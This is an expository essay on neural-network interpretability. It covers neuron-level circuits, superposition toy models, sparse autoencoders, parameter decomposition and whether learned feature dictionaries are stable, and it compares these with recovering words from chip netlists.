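Most of what language models do isn't arithmetic, and outside arithmetic it is less obvious what would make neurons form a group. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether single neurons are useful units. Their main task was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They estimated how much each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B affected the choice, kept the most important neurons, and replaced the activation of each remaining neuron with its average.

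About 200 neurons, counting the same neuron separately at each word, preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained models that rewrite activations as sums of learned directions, needed about as many units. Neurons looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the layer's outputs instead of the neurons' activations, which made the circuits about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues suggest that the activations work better because the nonlinearity gives them a privileged basis.

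They also looked at how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons. From these they chose 23 whose descriptions, written by a language model, were especially meaningful. The 23 fell into six groups, with names such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the group's activations changed the model's top answer in ways that matched the group's supposed role. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states.

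The "Dallas" group has two neurons. According to their descriptions, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. If the descriptions are accurate, perhaps neither neuron identifies Dallas by itself, which would be another case of partial readings. But a single neuron can also have a large effect. By adjusting one neuron in the "say a capital" group, Arora and colleagues could switch the top answer from the capital to the state for most of their 50 questions.

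These groups are based on what the neurons seem to mean, not on their weights or on how often they respond together. Some also span much of the network. The "capital" group has neurons in layers 3 to 20, whereas DANA never groups flip-flops from different stages. Such a group may be closer to a path that information takes through several words than to a single word. Arora and colleagues say their circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needs principled ways to cluster neurons. They report that a follow-up tool, ADAG, largely addresses this.

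### Networks with few connections

Another option is to train networks to have useful arrows from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes language models trained so that most of their weights are zero. On a set of simple tasks, their circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that performed similarly at language modelling. These circuits were enough to do the tasks, and the models did much worse without them.

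Single weights also seem easier to understand in these models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained individually. For comparison, it also tests Pythia-70m, a small language model with ordinary dense connections, and concludes that the same isn't true of dense models.

In a weight-sparse network, two neurons can have different predecessors, so a program could compare their connections as DANA compares those of flip-flops. We don't know whether this would reveal anything like words. Sparse training might even make groups rarer, because a feature that one neuron can represent doesn't need a group. Sparse training also produces a new network, while most people who want to understand a language model already have a dense one.

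The OpenAI paper tries to connect sparse models to existing dense ones with "bridges", linear maps that convert each model's activations into the other's. If the bridges are accurate enough, researchers could look for groups in the sparse model and then translate them into the dense one. But a linear map can turn one neuron in the sparse model into a direction that involves many neurons in the dense model, so a group in the sparse model may not be a group of neurons in the dense model.

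## What changes when one neuron serves many features?

Each bit of a word carries part of a single number, whereas each neuron in superposition carries part of many features, which later layers have to separate again. Elhage and colleagues showed how this can work in networks small enough to draw.

### Five features in two dimensions

Their simplest network takes a list x of feature values, compresses it into a shorter list h, and tries to restore the original:

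h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i. The second line takes the reading of h along each feature's direction, adds an offset, and applies the ReLU. The features are artificial. Each is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises

L = Σ I_i · (x_i − x'_i)², with the sum over all features and inputs,

where I_i is the importance of feature i.

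With five features and two hidden units, the number of features the network stored depended on their sparsity. When the features were dense, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, in directions that formed a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, and all other pairs are 144° apart. If the directions have length 1, a feature with value 1 adds cos 72° = 0.31 to the readings of its two neighbours and cos 144° = −0.81 to the readings of the other two. The table shows the readings before the offset and the ReLU.

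| Active features | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

In the first row, the ReLU removes the negative readings and an offset of −0.31 removes the two small positive ones. The offset also lowers the reading of feature 1 to 0.69, but longer direction vectors can make up for that. The second row fails because the highest reading belongs to feature 2, which is off. The network can tolerate some failures at 90% sparsity, because two or more of the five features are active in only 8% of inputs, compared with 81% at 50% sparsity.

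Without the ReLU, the network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the simplest case, two features in one dimension. As the features become sparser, a decoder with a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly, while any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

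The two hidden units in the pentagon network have no privileged basis, so they aren't neurons in the strict sense. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained other networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented one feature when the features were active at least half the time. When they were active at most 4% of the time, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if every feature has its own pair, each neuron serves four features.

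A neuron that responds to several features isn't proof of superposition. Suppose two features are represented across two neurons, with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, so the readings don't interfere. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by overlapping directions from which a decoder can still recover the features, rather than by what single neurons respond to.

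It is unclear how much of the toy models' geometry carries over to real networks. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) offers a theory of the shapes in the toy models. But real features differ in importance and frequency, and some tend to occur together, which distorts the shapes.

### How large is the search?

If each wire belongs to exactly one group, there are two ways to sort two wires into groups and 4,140 ways to sort eight. Possible sets of directions can't be counted this way, because each direction can vary continuously. Even in a plane, with every angle rounded to the nearest degree, there are about 49 billion ways to choose five different directions, and an analyst wouldn't know in advance that there were five.

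The disadvantage of searching for directions is that it is hard to tell when one is right, whereas a bitslice either matches or doesn't. The size of the search space alone doesn't make the search harder, since the 1,342 flip-flops in Maggie also have an astronomical number of possible groupings, and the wiring rules out most of them. A continuous search even has an advantage, because a direction that is one degree off gives nearly the right reading, and training can gradually improve a poor guess.

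The difference between groups and directions is also one of degree, because a wire can belong to several words. Meade and colleagues noted that synthesis may merge two redundant wires into one that serves two words. A designer can also treat the top four bits of a register as a separate number. If we allow any overlap, eight wires have 255 possible groups, and any collection of those groups is a possible answer, for a total of about 6 × 10^76. But a shared wire still carries one definite bit, and reading it as part of one word doesn't affect the other, whereas two features that share a neuron interfere with each other.

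### Registers that hold different variables

Chips also reuse hardware. A processor register may hold a loop counter at one moment and a memory address the next. Compilers can assign two variables to the same register if the program never needs both at once. The control logic determines which variable is in the register at each clock tick, so an analyst who understands that logic knows how to read the bits.

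Superposition follows a similar rule. In small experiments, Elhage and colleagues found that features that never occur together tended to share a dimension, pointing in opposite directions along it. Features that always occur together tended to get perpendicular directions. Sparse features are also usually active one at a time. In the pentagon network at 90% sparsity, when at least one feature is active, exactly one is active about 80% of the time.

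In the remaining 20%, the network holds the sum of several features, whereas a register holds the sum of a counter and an address only if the program has added them. The network also has no separate control signal to identify the active features, so the same two activations must show both which features are active and how strong they are.

### Sparse autoencoders

To read a network in superposition, we need directions that nobody has labelled. A sparse autoencoder learns candidates from a large sample of activation vectors. For each vector a, it computes

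z = ReLU(E·a + e)

â = D·z + d

where E and D are tables of learned weights and e and d are learned offsets. Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of D is its direction. There are usually many more latents than neurons. The classic training loss for one vector is

L = |a − â|² + λ · Σ z_i.

The first term penalises errors in the copy of a, and the second favours copies that use few latents. The columns of D have a fixed length because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making z small and D large.

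In the pentagon example, a = (−0.81, 0.59) when feature 3 is active at strength 1. Suppose training has found the five directions, and E and e multiply each reading by 1.45 and then subtract 0.45.

| Latent | Reading of a along its direction | After scaling and offset | Value of the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.81 | −1.62 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.81 | −1.62 | 0 |

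The output is 1 times direction 3, which equals a exactly, so the loss is just the penalty, λ. But 1.62 times direction 2 plus 1.62 times direction 4 also equals a, so an accurate copy isn't enough to identify the active feature. The penalty favors the first answer, because the second has a penalty of 3.24λ. The penalty also makes latent 3 slightly too small. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest when latent 3 is 0.9 instead of 1.

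Bricken and others applied sparse autoencoders to a language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), and Templeton and others applied them to a much larger one, Claude 3 Sonnet, the following year. According to Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, the second group found about twelve million interpretable features. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to images of it. The group thought the model probably had orders of magnitude more features than they had found.

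Later tests have been less encouraging. Shi and colleagues report that in a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and others, sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Evaluations of flip-flop groupings had the same problem, since putting each flip-flop in its own group often matched the NMI of a serious grouping program.

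Shi and colleagues find that the trained directions still help to detect and change particular behaviours in some settings. But a latent that people can describe well may have no role in the network's computation. Separately trained dictionaries also give different sets of features.

### Splitting the weights

Even good directions would not show how the network computes. We could calculate the connection between a feature in one layer and a feature in the next by multiplying the weights along their directions, but in superposition this produces connections that serve no purpose. The pentagon network's only task is to copy each feature, yet the product WᵀW links every feature to every other, with strength 0.31 or −0.81. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, and consider them a central obstacle to explaining a network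 as a whole, as opposed to its behaviour on one input. Netlists don't have this problem, because two flip-flops either have a path of gates between them or don't.

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead. A small layer shows the idea:

y_1 = 3x_1 + x_2

y_2 = x_1 + 3x_2

Suppose that in the data the two inputs are always either equal or opposite. We can write the layer as the sum of two components:

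- Component A reads x_1 + x_2 and adds twice that amount to both outputs.
- Component B reads x_1 − x_2, adds it to y_1 and subtracts it from y_2.

For the input (1, 1), A gives the whole output, (4, 4), and B gives (0, 0). For (1, −1), A gives (0, 0) and B gives the whole output, (2, −2). Each input needs only one component, although it uses all four weights. The weight from x_2 to y_1 is 1, the sum of 2 from A and −1 from B. We could also split the layer by input neuron, and the parts would still add up to the original, but each of these inputs would then need both parts.

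In general, a component c reads along a direction v_c and writes along a direction u_c. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) writes the layer's output as

ŷ = Σ g_c · (v_c · x) · u_c,

where g_c depends on the input and is zero when the component isn't needed. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) lists four requirements. The components must add up to the original weights, each must be as simple as possible, and each input must use as few as possible. Finally, removing any combination of the inactive components must leave the network's output unchanged.

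The standard way to split a matrix into read and write directions is singular value decomposition, which would find A and B in this example. But its directions are always perpendicular, and it finds no more components than the matrix has rows or columns. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) therefore rules it out for mechanisms in superposition. The paper instead proposes a method that estimates how much each component matters for an input, runs the network with only the most important ones, and trains them to reproduce the original output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) has the same goal. Its method, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, uses simpler components and learns when each one is needed, instead of always keeping a fixed number.

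Researchers first tested these methods on toy models. By July 2026 they had applied them to a four-block transformer with 28 million parameters, excluding embeddings. That model is still hundreds of times smaller than Llama-3.1-8B. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* reduces the computation needed by recovering only the components that handle a chosen set of inputs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies a newer version of these methods to a language model.

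A component is more like a module in a netlist than a word. It performs an operation, and v_c and u_c correspond to the words at its inputs and outputs. Subramanyan and colleagues also found modules first, then identified words from the modules' inputs and outputs. But a gate is either entirely in a module or not in it at all, while a weight can be divided among many components, some of which may cancel each other.

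### More gates than neurons

A network can also compute in superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. The direct method, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), takes two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons would cover only 20 features. Each neuron worked on one feature when the features were dense, but every neuron worked on many when each feature was active only 0.1% of the time.

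Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, proved that a network can compute more logic gates than it has neurons. Their main example takes m bits and computes the AND of every pair. One neuron can compute one AND, as ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1), but at one neuron per pair, 100 bits would need 4,950 neurons. They instead connect each neuron to a random selection of the bits, with weights of 1 and an offset of −1, so it responds when at least two of its bits are on. To read the AND of two bits, we average the neurons that connect to both.

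Suppose each of 1,000 neurons connects to each bit with probability 0.1. About ten neurons then connect to both bits in any given pair. If only bits 7 and 12 are on, the readings are roughly as follows.

| Pair to read | Share of its neurons that respond | Reading | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 12 | all | 1 | 1 |
| 7 and 30 | those that also connect to 12, about 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 30 and 31 | those that also connect to 7 and 12, about 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 0 |

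On average, a threshold of 0.5 separates the true AND from the false ones, but with only ten neurons per pair some readings would be wrong by chance. The proof uses larger groups of neurons. It also requires that only a few bits are on at once, because each extra active bit adds interference.

For large m, the number of neurons grows only as a power of log m. If the input bits are themselves in superposition, it grows roughly as √m for one layer. Errors would build up over several layers, so Hänni and colleagues add an error-correcting layer after each layer of gates. A network about m^(2/3) neurons wide can then imitate a Boolean circuit m gates wide and many layers deep, on nearly all inputs for which few of the circuit's wires are on.

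The theorem alone doesn't show that superposition helps in a small network. The basic proof needs about (ln m)^8/ε² neurons, where m is the number of bits and ε is the permitted error in a reading. If we set the unknown constant factor to 1 and ε to 0.1, this is fewer than one neuron per pair only above about 400,000 bits. Better constructions may save neurons with far fewer bits.

Adler and Shavit derive a limit on such savings. A fixed network architecture whose parameters take up B bits can compute at most 2^B different functions. To be able to compute features for any choice of m' pairs of inputs, one feature per pair, a network needs at least about m' log m' bits of parameters, because there are so many possible choices. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights, so with a constant number of bits per weight it can compute at most about n²/log n features. For 1,000 neurons, that is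 on the order of 100,000, ignoring constants. The number of features the layer could store without computing them is much larger, growing exponentially with n.

This limit doesn't contradict the much smaller networks that compute all pairs, because it applies when a network's weights have to record which pairs to compute, and a network that computes every pair has no choice to record. Reading any particular AND still takes its own set of weights, which the neuron count doesn't include. Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to their limit. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes its advantage over the earlier deep networks to thresholding after every stage, which removes the accumulated noise. But the basic version allows only two active inputs. The resources required for v active inputs include a factor of v · 2^v, which is about 21 million for v = 20.

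How wide a layer must be also depends on which errors matter. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) store m bits along random directions, with k of them active, and read the AND of every pair with a separate unit. They calculate the width needed for the expected number of wrong answers to approach zero, and the width needed for the chance of any wrong answer to approach zero. The table gives their result when k is tiny compared with m, and applies their fuller formulas to a million bits with ten active. These examples are rough because the formulas are exact only in the limit.

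| Standard | Threshold | Limiting width | Width for m = 1,000,000 and k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors near zero | halfway | 16k · ln m | about 2,600 |
| Chance of any error near zero | halfway | 8k · ln m | about 2,200 |
| Expected number of errors near zero | optimised | 4k · ln m | about 1,500 |
| Chance of any error near zero | optimised | 2k · ln m | about 1,400 |

The first standard is stricter because errors come in clusters. One unusually bad reading of a bit can spoil every AND that uses it, so a rare input adds many errors to the average. On a chip, a faulty select line likewise corrupts a whole word at once.

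*Circuits in Superposition*, a post on the Alignment Forum, extends the theory from single gates to small networks inside a large one. How many fit depends on the total number of parameters, not the number of neurons, which agrees with the limit Adler and Shavit proved. The post's calculation for several layers was wrong, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* gives a corrected construction. *Rotations in Superposition* tests the framework on a network with hand-set weights. A comment under the post reports that the framework works in some conditions, but that networks small enough to run on a laptop leave little room for superposition.

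All of this shows what networks can do, but not what training produces. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained a small network on the all-pairs task and found a dense circuit, in which many neurons contribute to each answer. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), a network trained to minimise squared errors learned half of its 100 features perfectly and ignored the rest. When trained to minimise the fourth power of the errors, which punishes large errors more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. Hänni and colleagues point out that real features may not be binary or sparse, and concede that their whole picture "could turn out to be thoroughly confused".

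### What grouping neurons would miss

If an analyst sorts the neurons of the 1,000-neuron network into groups, as DANA sorts flip-flops, there can be at most 1,000 groups. The network computes 4,950 ANDs, so at least 3,950 of them have no group of their own, however good the program is. In a 1,000-neuron network close to the limit of n²/log n features, at most about 1% of the features could have their own group.

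The neurons don't form natural groups that a similarity score could detect, because each connects to about ten random bits and two neurons typically share only one. Removing neurons one at a time wouldn't help much either. Each neuron contributes to about 50 ANDs but supplies only a tenth of each reading, so removing it slightly weakens many answers without destroying any.

Grouping neurons would work if the groups could overlap. The right group for the AND of bits 7 and 12 is the ten or so neurons that connect to both bits. An analyst who can see which bits feed which neurons can find this group as easily as tracing two wires forwards on a chip. But a program that allows each unit only one group, as overlap resolution does in netlists, would discard almost all of these groups.

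When the input bits are in superposition, the list of connections is no longer visible. Each neuron's ten bits are spread over all the units in the previous layer, so the neuron has weights from all of them. Adler and Shavit's construction hides the connections in the same way. They write matrices with a separate row or column for each feature, then multiply them together so that only n × n matrices remain. The result resembles a netlist after synthesis has merged the logic across module boundaries.

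An analyst who knew the input directions could undo much of this. Multiplying a neuron's weights by the direction of each input feature gives approximately the original list of connections, and the overlapping groups follow from that list. Known directions in one layer can therefore lead to features in the next, much as a known word leads to others by word propagation. However, the analyst still needs a correct set of directions. The list is also easy to read only because the construction uses weights of 0 and 1. *Compressed Computation* reports similarly simple weights in a trained network but describes them as unlikely outside toy models.

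Even a correct reading doesn't prove that the network uses the feature. Hänni and colleagues show that an analyst can read the AND of any two bits from a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights. They suggest that some features found by sparse autoencoders may have the same origin. A gate on a chip can also be useless, but the analyst can check where its output wire goes. The analyst can't do this for an AND that exists only as a weighted sum of neurons, because it has no wire of its own.

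## Does a network have one correct set of features?

An analyst who recovers words from a test circuit can usually check them against the source code. Trained networks have no equivalent, so researchers working on a language model can instead check features against a property with a known answer, such as the first letter of a word, or run the same method twice and compare the results. Two runs could agree and both be wrong, but if they disagree, at most one has found the one correct set.

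### Words that synthesis removes

Source code isn't a perfect answer key for a chip either. Suppose a designer writes "t = a + b" and then "y = t + c". A synthesis tool may add all three numbers without ever computing t. At each position, a full adder takes a_i, b_i and c_i and outputs a sum bit p_i and a carry q_i. If p and q are the words that these bits form, then

p + 2q = a + b + c,

and a single ordinary adder finishes the job. If the inputs are 13, 6 and 5, p is 14 and q is 5, so the adder outputs 14 + 10 = 24. The designer's t would be 19, but the circuit has no wires for it. The circuit does have p and q, which the source code never mentions. They are good words by the standard of the aggregation problem, because a short law connects them to the inputs and the output.

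Synthesis can also re-encode a word. For example, the tool may give each of a controller's four states, numbered 0 to 3, its own flip-flop. If "run" is state 2, the flip-flops hold 0100 during "run", which is 4 under the place-value formula. Published scores mostly don't cover words like t because the scores are based on groups of flip-flops, which often keep their names from the source code. An analyst can therefore recover a netlist's structure correctly without recovering every word the designer wrote.

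### When do activations determine the dictionary?

A sparse autoencoder assumes that each activation vector is a weighted sum of a few directions from a fixed dictionary. Even if this is true, two different combinations of directions might give the same vector. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a classic condition that rules this out for combinations of at most m directions, which is that the dictionary's spark is greater than 2m. The spark is the smallest number of directions in the dictionary that are linearly dependent, meaning that they add up to zero with nonzero weights. If two different combinations gave the same vector, subtracting one from the other would give zero using at most 2m directions, so the spark would be at most 2m.

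In the pentagon network, all the directions lie in a plane, so any three are dependent and the spark is 3. The condition holds only for m = 1, which is why direction 3 could also be written as a sum of directions 2 and 4. In 768 dimensions the spark can be as high as 769, which would allow 384 active directions. Sparse autoencoders typically use fewer than 100, so the condition seems easy to meet, but it applies only to exact sums, and real autoencoders leave an error. Because of this error, two combinations that give almost the same vector are nearly as much of a problem as two that give the same vector.

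The restricted isometry property deals with this. It requires that

(1 − δ)·|z|² ≤ |Dz|² ≤ (1 + δ)·|z|²

for every z with at most k nonzero entries and some small δ. This means that any k directions must be nearly perpendicular. With 4,096 directions and k = 40, there are about 3 × 10^96 combinations to check. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore check only combinations that occur in the data. They prove that two autoencoders will have nearly the same dictionary, and nearly the same active latents for each input, under these conditions:

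- Both copy the activations with little error.
- The directions active on any two inputs, taken together, are nearly perpendicular.
- The combinations of active latents vary enough. For each latent, for example, some pairs of inputs must have only that latent in common.
- The strengths of the active latents also vary enough.

Two dictionaries count as "the same" here even if their latents are in a different order or some of their directions have opposite signs. The theorem implies only that separate runs would agree, not that the dictionary matches the features the network uses.

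Real activations probably violate some of these conditions. In one of Nelson and colleagues' tests on a language model, a standard autoencoder left a squared error of 0.166 on vectors of length 1, which isn't very small. Hierarchies of features could also violate the third condition. For example, every input that contains the word "short" also contains a word starting with S, so if a dictionary had a perfect latent for each property, two inputs could never share only the "short" latent.

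Even a stable dictionary doesn't always determine which latents activate. Nelson and colleagues construct one for which two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well but activate different latents.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each had 32,768 latents, and both received the same eight billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. They differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

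To compare them, Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one with a latent in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. This measure is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They did this once with the encoder's directions and once with the decoder's, and counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. That threshold allows an angle of about 45°, but it is well above chance, because random directions in 768 dimensions rarely have a similarity above 0.1.

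Paulo and Belrose found that only 42% of the latents were shared between runs with different seeds. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical run appeared in none of the others. For Llama 3 8B and a dictionary of 131,000 latents, two runs shared 30%. An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), had found its training robust across two seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier tests used smaller dictionaries and a ReLU, whereas theirs used TopK, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. Both differences matter, since overlap fell as dictionaries grew and was higher with a ReLU.

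Some of the unshared latents are easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the latent paired with it in the other run responds to something unrelated. A single run can therefore miss features that people would find meaningful.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Agreement between runs was higher than the 42% for Pythia, but the dictionaries were half the size and the test compared only decoder directions.

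Removing the stable latents also damaged the autoencoder's reconstructions and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number roughly makes up for unstable latents being active less often. Unstable latents more often respond to surface details such as fragments of words. Even after ten billion tokens of training, about 8% of latents were still unstable.

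More data does help at first. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, an autoencoder trained on five million tokens had almost the same reconstruction quality as the larger run, but only 2% of the features matched closely. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. That 29% is hard to judge, because two runs on the full data might not match completely either. The paper also proves that the features from partial and full data eventually agree, but the proof assumes that all the best solutions have the same features. If they don't, more data won't settle which features are right.

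### What happens when the dictionary grows?

The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend on how many latents its user chooses. With more latents, one latent often splits into several more specific ones. For example, Bricken and others found that a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

At first glance, this resembles a 32-bit word that can also be read as four bytes. The internet address 192.168.1.10 is four 8-bit numbers, but a chip can also treat it as the single number 3,232,235,786. If B_3 to B_0 are the bytes, then

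value = 2^24·B_3 + 2^16·B_2 + 2^8·B_1 + B_0.

In the same chip, it can be correct to read 32 wires both as one 32-bit value and as four separate bytes. For example, one circuit might compare whole addresses while another checks only the top byte. The analyst can tell which reading a circuit uses from its gates, because an adder for one 32-bit value has a carry chain through all 32 positions, while an adder for four separate bytes has no carries between bytes.

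Each reading of the 32 wires can be recovered exactly from the other. A general base64 latent, however, doesn't record whether the text contains a letter or a digit, so it can't replace the specific latents, although they can replace it if they cover all its cases. In this respect, splitting a latent is more like adding a decoder than regrouping bits.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether any dictionary size gives a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (impossible to divide further). To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A latent that improves the smaller dictionary's reconstructions adds information it lacked, while one that makes them worse probably duplicates information it already had. For GPT-2, 657 of the latents in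 a dictionary of 1,536 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768, and such latents tended to improve the reconstructions. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". A dictionary of 768 is very small, but they found new latents at each step up to 12,288.

Larger dictionaries may also combine features that were separate. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, one for each colour and one for each shape, and a blue square activates two of them. If the dictionary is large enough to have nine latents, one for each combination, only one needs to be active at a time, so a sparsity penalty favours that solution.

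Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. It rewrote the direction for "Einstein" as a sum of directions for scientists, famous people, German, and words that start with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variation in the directions. This is good evidence that many latents aren't atomic, but it doesn't show that these parts are the true atoms.

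### How a general feature disappears

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a more troublesome kind of splitting in *A is for Absorption*. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" and "short" as perpendicular directions of length 1, and both features have strength 1 when the word "short" appears. An autoencoder can learn a separate latent for each feature, or it can replace the "short" latent with one whose direction combines both. Either way, it can reproduce the network's activations perfectly, but the sparsity penalty differs.

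| Word | Separate latents | Penalty | With a combined latent | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | S = 1 | λ | S = 1 | λ |
| "short" | S = 1, short = 1 | 2λ | combined = 1.41 | 1.41λ |

Training therefore favours the latent that combines "short" with "starts with S", and the separate "starts with S" latent stays off for that word. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and it works because "short" always starts with S. Their autoencoder perfectly recovered all four features of a toy model when the features were independent. But when one feature could appear only if another did, the latent for the more general feature stopped responding whenever the specific one was present.

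They found the same pattern in autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B. In one of them, latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S, but it didn't respond to "short". Latent 1085, which responds to forms of "short", was active instead. Its direction has a similarity of only 0.12 with the model's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 usually is on words starting with S, so it contributed about as much of the S direction as latent 6510 usually does.

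The group then asked the model for the word's first letter. Switching off latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for S far more than switching off any other latent. After they removed the S component from latent 1085, switching off the latent had no significant effect. So the model was using the first-letter information that latent 1085 carried.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. Wider and sparser autoencoders had more of it. Absorption makes latents risky to use as detectors. For instance, a latent that seems to track deception could stay off for a kind of deception that has its own latent.

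Synthesis tools also exploit cases where one signal implies another, but they change the circuit itself, whereas absorption happens in the autoencoder and leaves the network unchanged. Chanin and colleagues could still find the S direction with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled words, but a probe can only find a feature that someone has thought to label.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

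In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether agreement with human descriptions could be used to choose between dictionaries. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model then described a sample of latents and used the descriptions to predict where each latent would be active.

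The descriptions often worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. As a control, the group replaced the input to a trained model with fresh random noise for every token, and the descriptions did little better than chance. Text already has regular patterns, and a random network can pass some of them on, so an autoencoder can find interpretable latents in a network that has learned nothing.

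Heap and colleagues found that latents in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, whereas those in random models mostly responded to one or a few. They don't claim that trained networks have no features of their own. Gerasimov and colleagues found that repeated runs also distinguish trained models from random ones. On a random version of GPT-2, few latents were stable across seeds, even though many still had accurate descriptions. Stability is therefore a better check than description quality alone.

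### Can better training make the dictionaries agree?

Nelson and colleagues changed the autoencoder to try to meet the conditions of their theorem. They allowed latents to be negative, penalised active directions that weren't nearly perpendicular, and gave the encoder several steps instead of one. The table shows the average overlap between the active latents of two runs. The synthetic data came from a known dictionary of 4,096 random directions.

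| Autoencoder | Overlap on synthetic data | Overlap on Pythia-160M | Squared error on Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 11% | 40% | 0.166 |
| With negative latents | 49% | 63% | 0.177 |
| With the penalty as well | 49% | 53% | 0.179 |
| With all three changes | 99.7% | 38% | 0.148 |

The full method nearly solved the synthetic problem but did slightly worse than the standard one on a real model, Pythia. Nelson and colleagues blame the difficulty of training the full method. Another possibility is that Pythia's activations don't come from a fixed sparse dictionary, in which case there may be no single correct set of features for different runs to converge on. The synthetic test also put the standard method at a disadvantage, because about half of the active features had negative strengths, which that method can't represent.

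In nested dictionaries, often called Matryoshka dictionaries, the first few latents must reconstruct the activations as well as they can by themselves, and so must each successively larger set that includes them. This should discourage absorption, because if the smallest set has room for "starts with S" but not for "short", the S latent has to respond to "short" too. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* proposes a similar ordering to help separate training runs learn the same features.

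Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related method, which trains one dictionary to work with different numbers of active latents. On GPT-2, it raised the share of stable latents from 52% to 72% and cut the share of unstable ones from 10% to 3%, but the dictionary explained slightly less of the variation in the activations (87.6% instead of 89.2%). They also pooled latents from many runs, kept the ones that reappeared most often and briefly trained the result. The resulting dictionary was more stable and almost as accurate. But choosing latents because they reappear could also keep mistakes that all the runs share.

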